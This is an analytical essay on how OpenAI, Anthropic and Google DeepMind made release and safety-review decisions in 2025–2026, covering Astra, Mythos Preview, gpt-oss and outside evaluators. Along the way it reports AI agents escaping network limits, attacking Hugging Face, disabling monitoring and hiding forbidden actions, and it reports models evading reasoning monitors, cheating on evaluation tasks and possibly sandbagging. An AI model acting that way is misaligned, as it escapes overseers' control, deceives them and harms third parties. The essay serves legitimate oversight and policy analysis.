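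These rules were soon tested again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). The company has since built what it calls a control room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt expensive work at short notice, but it attributes these pauses to the company as a whole and has not published who ordered them.

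### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

Astra, a separate model, had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that threshold, and it released Astra two days later.

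Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

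Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on when Astra began to count as Critical. If it was 7 August, OpenAI only partly halted work, because it paused many workloads but continued smaller ones under stricter controls. If it was 1 September, OpenAI had by then described new safeguards and could argue that it had specified them. OpenAI decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and when the safeguards are good enough, so it would be difficult for the company to break the rule by its own judgment.

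There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also worked out how an ordinary user could gain full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking the release was safe anyway. The first was that Astra was harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also had filters and monitoring for requests that Astra failed to refuse. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

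Second, Astra was better at staying within its instructions. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra went after them in none.

Zero is an impressive result, but it is easy to overinterpret. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to the model's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to include incriminating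 information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. The release relied on monitoring that reasoning as one of its safeguards.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own conclusion, but it did not publish a pass mark. *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% but not whether 85% would have stopped the launch. It also does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or name anyone who approved the release. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. It remains unknown what his advisers recommended and whether the committee reviewed it.

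OpenAI's test does not consider benefits, but its leaders' view of them favours release. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have argued on OpenAI's website that a future in which many people have access to powerful AI is safer, because society can then build up defences, as it did with seat belts and traffic laws for cars (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The argument is reasonable for a model that helps defenders repair their software. But someone who believes it will think a delay harms safety as well as business, which makes it more important to know who was arguing for delay.

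### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had dropped the plan. Internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and the model's handling of tasks without authorisation, according to the summary in Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

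News reports disagreed about whether this was a cancellation or a delay, but OpenAI's later wording suggests a delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" a model when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. It gives no release date.

The company was still willing to release some dangerous models. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, which its researchers had used to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It makes sense to treat the two models differently. Vetting customers helps when the main danger is a criminal user, but it gives much less protection against a model that exceeds its authority, because the customer never asked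 for the harmful action.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly point to GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of internal review working. The company found a problem before the public did and gave up a planned launch in a highly competitive market. Giving up a launch is better evidence of good faith than approving one, because it costs the company money. Together with the training pauses, this decision makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's safety process is only for show.

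But outsiders can't tell who or what held the model back. OpenAI has not named the person or body responsible, published the failed tests, or said what result would allow the release. The Safety Advisory Group may have objected and persuaded Altman, the board's committee may have threatened to use its power, or Altman may have decided by himself. He also had reasons beyond the test results to be careful. California was already investigating the July attack, and in June the US government had been approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to a statement to staff quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026).

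Which of these possibilities is true affects what to expect in the next case, because managers who stop a release when they are worried may not be worried next time. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee or the advisory group stop a release that management wanted to make. In the India test, Microsoft bypassed the safety board, and Murati's testimony describes an alleged attempt by Altman to do the same. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is plainly better, but it doesn't show that its reviewers could have forced management to act that way.

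The November post does not settle the question. In it, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group was to review every deployment in scope, though the wording of a blog post is limited evidence of a change. OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company, which may eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

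### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the restructuring a year earlier. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He says the attack on Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development first.

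According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

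One of the state's two legal claims is that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly through misleading statements about safety. If a court agrees, companies could become legally accountable for their voluntary promises. That would strengthen frameworks like OpenAI's, though lawyers might also advise companies to promise less. Bonta has also used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

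The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state is asking a judge to weigh the benefits against the risks in OpenAI's place, although only after the event.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the company and the Foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, they would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits are probably the larger threat.

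OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also promised that OpenAI would keep cooperating with the attorney general.

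No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches discovery, California could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the board committee's records. A settlement before then might leave both confidential.

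## Anthropic: holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Five months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic faced a similar decision about a model with unusual hacking skills. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, and said it would not offer the model to the public. It would give access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

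Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, explains why the company held it back. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. The same flaw can help a defender write a patch or a criminal break in. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argued that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. He could think of only one earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-2, that its developer had at first kept entirely from the public, and it turned out to be harmless.

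Anthropic claimed that the benefit was a head start for defenders, who could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good as the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the model had already found thousands of zero-days across critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. These counts overstate the gain somewhat, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it.

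### Who got access

Anthropic chose the programme's partners. Eleven organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100m in usage credits and $4m in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June, after working with the partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. These had to meet requirements Anthropic set.

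The launch list makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, since a patch to Windows or Linux also protects people outside Glasswing. But the list consists mostly of very large American companies. Three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) sell access to the model through their cloud services, and Google competes directly with Anthropic. A hospital or a foreign power company that runs its own ageing software may have needed the model more than JPMorganChase did, but it had no right to make its case for access.

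Anthropic also gained a means of attack, since it could in theory have used the exploits itself, as thezvi pointed out. Usually only intelligence agencies hold comparable exploits, and elected officials at least nominally supervise those agencies. The US government later took away some of Anthropic's control over who its customers were, through export controls that interrupted access to a successor, Mythos 5, and through the recall of Claude Fable 5.

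### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, and the automation of research. Hacking is not among them, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track it.

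Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low for the dangers that the policy does cover. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would be low even if it released the model to everyone. So with its usual weapons filters in place, Anthropic could apparently have sold Mythos Preview to the public without breaking its own rules.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview was discretionary. Another chief executive, or the same one in a worse financial year, could have made the opposite decision. It would be unfair to call this a failure of the policy, which Anthropic limits to the most extreme harms and never presented as a complete list of reasons for caution.

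Anthropic writes "we decided" in its explanation of the decision and does not name a person or committee. It also does not specify how good at hacking a model must be before the company withholds it. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, though outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model.

Anthropic acknowledged limits in that evidence. Mythos Preview scored so high on many objective tests that they were no longer very informative, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and the opinions of employees who had used the model. Late in the process, Anthropic also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. In rare cases its models had taken clearly forbidden actions, and in even rarer cases they had seemed to hide them. Before giving staff an early version for widespread use on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour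 review of the model's behaviour, its first such review.

### Who signs, and when outsiders review

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect the same day. Anthropic had revised it four times by 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

The company now has to publish two kinds of document. One is a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters. The target was for its internal method to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, by January 2027. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had achieved this in October 2026.

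Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* covering all of its public models and the riskiest internal ones. In it, the company must assess the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Neither Google nor OpenAI promises to publish a benefit-risk judgement in this form. But the reports aren't tied to releases. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the risks but can leave the benefits until the next report, by which time customers may have been using the model for months.

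Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that the policy's main contribution is to bring uncertain judgements into a documented process. This helps critics, who can dispute a written argument more easily than a press release. The case on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 consists of eight claims, with conclusions such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

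The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, sign a Risk Report. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development that follows. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report afterwards. Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors.

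The board and the trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create (marginal risk). Either body can therefore veto a decision that relies on this argument, but if the two signatories conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need anyone else's consent.

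In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a 2023 LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter predicted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would not be a meaningful check. Since April 2026, the trust has had the added power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

Unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic must obtain a review only when the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that threshold a very high bar.

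The terms of such a review are good, because reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish anything that isn't confidential. SaferAI had found no such freedom to publish in any of the twelve frameworks it scored. The review comes late, though, usually after the chief executive has approved the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but even then a damning review would not oblige the company to change its plans.

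One way to meet the research threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal pace, or for Anthropic to expect that it will, plausibly because of automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But as worded, the duty to obtain a review depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having to obtain a review of its current models.

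### Pausing alone

Before version 3.0, the policy contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The new version replaced this with promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
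- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most common situation in the industry. The first two also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information, so the default is to go ahead. Anthropic remains free to pause anyway and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

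Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the others. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. The company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

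This argument can be right for each company and still produce a bad result. Suppose three companies have similar models and, to use invented numbers, the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if one company releases its model, 4.5% if two do and 5% if all three do. A company that holds back alone lowers the risk from 5% to 4.5%. Its pause does harm if losing its safety research raises the risk from the other two by more than that half a percentage point.

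But each of the three companies can make the same calculation. Each reports that its release adds half a percentage point of risk, for a total of 1.5 points, while the public faces a 5% risk. No company reports the remaining 3.5 points, even though the companies could remove the entire 5% risk by stopping together. The standard can also fall over time, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to relax theirs. The same could happen under Google DeepMind's similar allowance for competitors' models.

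Anthropic's rules provide some protection against this. If the company relies on marginal risk when the industry-wide danger is high, it must publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, so in the example it would have to disclose the whole 5%. It could still go ahead if the board and the trust agreed.

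Mythos Preview gives each side some support. Anthropic could not stop others from developing the capability for long, since OpenAI had a model with a Critical cyber rating by September. But the delay gave defenders several months to find and repair flaws, so one company's restraint had some value even though its competitors continued their work. OpenAI and Google then restricted their own most dangerous cyber tools, though possibly for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's example. The case is weaker evidence about pausing development, because Anthropic kept training new models throughout.

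Anthropic came closer to pausing alone on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. On either account, Anthropic voluntarily took roughly the step it had stopped promising to take.

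Critics still want Anthropic to promise to slow down or stop unilaterally. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting Anthropic, because it abandons such commitments. Amodei answered with a list that included the delay of Mythos. thezvi agreed that the items on Amodei's list had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced the decision in several cases. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model, which a company that considered only its immediate revenue would not have done. It could still earn some revenue from partners, for whom it set a price of $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) of input and $125 per million of output. It also had a commercial reason for caution, since a wave of attacks carried out with Claude would have hurt its business.

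Amodei does not want companies to keep this power. He has called for a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and regulators could block a model's release or even its internal use. He would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already pledged to do. Such a law could have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to everyone. None of the five principles Mathur lists covers who should get a dangerous model when the public can't, which was the other half of the April decision.

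## An outside review before an irreversible release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, copy and retrain the model. By publishing them, OpenAI gave up the option to widen or narrow access as it learned more, an option Anthropic kept with Claude Mythos Preview. The two models were OpenAI's first open language models since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

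The benefits and risks of an open-weights release are especially hard to judge because the company can't correct a mistake. OpenAI can't change the answers of gpt-oss models that people have downloaded or switch them off, as Google could with Bard after launch, and it can't ban a user who turns out to be a criminal. The company trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can train that behaviour away.

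The invented release described earlier offers society $5bn of benefit and carries some chance of $400bn of harm. Suppose the company can withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, which prevents three quarters of the harm. The release then breaks even for society at a 5% chance of harm. If the company can't withdraw the model, the release breaks even at 1.25%. At a 2% chance of harm, selling access to the model has an expected gain of $3bn, while publishing the same model's weights has an expected loss of $3bn.

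That comparison is a little unfair to open weights because it assumes equal benefits. OpenAI argued in *Open weights and AI for all* that people could run and adapt the models on their own infrastructure, and that this would help emerging markets and smaller organisations. For example, a clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company could use gpt-oss on its own machines. OpenAI could never cut it off or raise the price, so the benefits of the release are as hard to revoke as the risks.

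Irreversibility is also a reason to delay a release, since a company can still publish the weights later. Sam Altman postponed the launch in July 2025 for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*. When he released the models a few weeks later, he wrote that "far more good than bad will come from it", a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*. This is much the same test as Google's, and again the company applies it to its own release.

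### What OpenAI tested

Evaluators learn little about what an attacker could do with an open model if they test only the released version. On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version OpenAI had retrained beat the expert baseline.

OpenAI therefore asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model until it reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. Its staff played the attacker, using copies that the company did not release. They assumed the attacker was skilled and well funded but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's management, reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

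This finding mattered more than it would have for a commercial product. OpenAI can release a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards, but an attacker can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model. A High rating would probably have ruled out publishing the weights.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, states slightly more cautiously that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. The paper probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI had not retrained the competing open models. The answer also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. It began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with a model from DeepSeek, but two strong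 competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was under way.

The marginal-risk argument, which Anthropic also uses, has a particular weakness for open models. Each advance in open models permanently raises the baseline of danger against which the next company will measure its own model, because nobody can withdraw an open model, whereas a company can lower the baseline by withdrawing a dangerous commercial one.

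The tests also measured only what retraining could achieve in 2025. If someone discovers a better technique, OpenAI can test gpt-oss again but can't withdraw it. OpenAI later relied on the same assessment for gpt-oss-safeguard, models derived from the first two. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the reason, which is that OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. That is sensible, but any error in the original assessment now affects both releases.

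### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to examine its method as outside reviewers. SecureBio also tested the model, while METR describes only reviewing OpenAI's methods and results.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk, either on drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or on adding tests. It also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. A two-month experiment would have been out of scope even if METR considered it essential.

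METR first received material from a trial of the method on another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, including a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a one-hour session. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it later ran the gpt-oss experiments.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them marked as highly urgent. They went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group.

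| Subject | METR's recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. The difference is probably one urgent request that METR considered only partly met. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reported 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. (The two organisations must have counted differently somewhere. METR's figures leave six urgent recommendations for the other reviewers, who can have made only five in total.)

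The review improved the evidence. Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test might determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, then ran all the models again. It also built a similar test from procedures not available online. The retrained gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's expert benchmarks on both tests.

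METR could confirm that OpenAI had measured the model more carefully, but it could not check whether those results were low enough to avoid a High rating. It had asked for clear criteria for that rating, and OpenAI replied that it reached such decisions through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

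A non-disclosure agreement also required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. The reference was in METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the one urgent point on which it still had concerns.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it approves outside assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. For gpt-oss, it had outside assessors review its methods rather than run the experiments themselves, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so.

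METR judged the method of the risk test but did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, and nobody had asked it to weigh the benefits. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision" to release, and left the final determination of risk to OpenAI's wider process. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or someone he had designated was responsible for the decision. The release may well have been right, given that people could already download models of similar ability. But OpenAI would have been free to publish the weights even if METR had reported that the experiments were worthless.

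### Reviewing a safety case from outside

A review of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases had almost the opposite strengths. Barrett and colleagues assembled six reviewers with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Google clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. The case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released the year before, so the review came too late to affect the release decision.

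Google had argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google reasoned that an AI would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

The reviewers doubted that an AI would need so much stealth. Google had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2bn or more. The fault was accidental, but it shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. Their other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460m through faulty code in 2012, which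 is below the reviewers' own $1bn financial threshold for severe harm.

They had to choose their own threshold for "severe harm" because Google had not defined the term in the safety case. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether Google had used the safety case in its release decision. They found the test results moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on those tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Google had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

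None of these faults shows that Gemini was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues claim only that an outside review can expose blind spots and clarify what a safety case does and does not justify. They consider the gaps typical of the field and praise Google for publishing the case. They also argue that tests of a model's behaviour alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment, so a more favourable review of the same tests would not have been enough.

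METR saw confidential material and changed the experiments before the release, but OpenAI set the question METR reviewed and approved METR's text. Barrett and colleagues could question Google's whole argument, but they spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google might have had on file. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

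### How limited access produces false reassurance

When evaluators find no dangerous ability, either the model lacks it or they failed to bring it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. A thorough evaluation would detect it 90% of the time and a rushed one 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If both evaluations find nothing when run separately, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2% based on the thorough one, but only to about 15% based on the rushed one.

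Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three aspects, each of which affects how much a clean result is worth:

- **Access to the model.** With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it on their own data. White-box access is complete. Evaluators who can only send requests may miss abilities that retraining or internal inspection would reveal.
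- **Information.** Evaluators may learn about the training data, the safeguards, the tools the model will have and the company's own test results. Without this, they may test the wrong thing or mistake a refusal for an inability.
- **Time.** Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

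More of one aspect doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A reviewer who can only send requests to the model may not find a hidden backdoor even after a month, and full access is of little use to a reviewer who has only a few days.

Charnock and colleagues combine the aspects into three levels. The lowest, AL1, gives evaluators black-box access, limited information and at least 20 business days. It provides only basic assurance. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detailed information, and they think the leading companies could offer it now. AL3 adds white-box access and might suit cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Anyone can use these methods on gpt-oss, but only because OpenAI has already published the weights.

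Companies have real reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator who learns to get around a model's filters could leak the method, and some technical outputs can reveal how a company built its model. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders takes staff time and can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. OpenAI has since tried longer assessments inside the company.

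The most important gap in the gpt-oss review was that METR did not have OpenAI's thresholds for a High rating, and confidentiality is a poor explanation for it. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had already read transcripts from a model that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. The thresholds were hardly more sensitive than those transcripts. METR suggests that companies give outside reviewers their current thresholds before each evaluation, which would also make it harder for companies to change the thresholds after seeing the results.

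## Evaluators working inside the company: OpenAI's 2026 pilot

METR judged the gpt-oss experiments from outside, using what OpenAI chose to show it. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works on the company's premises and computers but is paid by another organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators and give them the access an employee has. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

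Outside evaluators usually see only what the company thinks to give them, while an employee can search the code, read past discussions about a test, and ask a colleague why the team dropped it.

METR ran into this limit in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR was somewhat reassured, because if OpenAI could catch and report such open misbehaviour, it would probably catch something worse. But if a later model behaves better, evaluators won't know whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

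### Six days on site

OpenAI had let outsiders into its offices before Altman made his pledge. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated there. They had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

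The investigators could not fully establish what the agents had been trying to do. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that they lacked good approaches for understanding the activity and aims of AI agents that work together. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the results were often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand.

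Mother Jones called this "not exactly a complete study". That is true, but the investigators disclosed this weakness, and three people reading by hand would have covered much less. A more important limitation is that the investigators studied an incident that was already public rather than looking for unreported problems.

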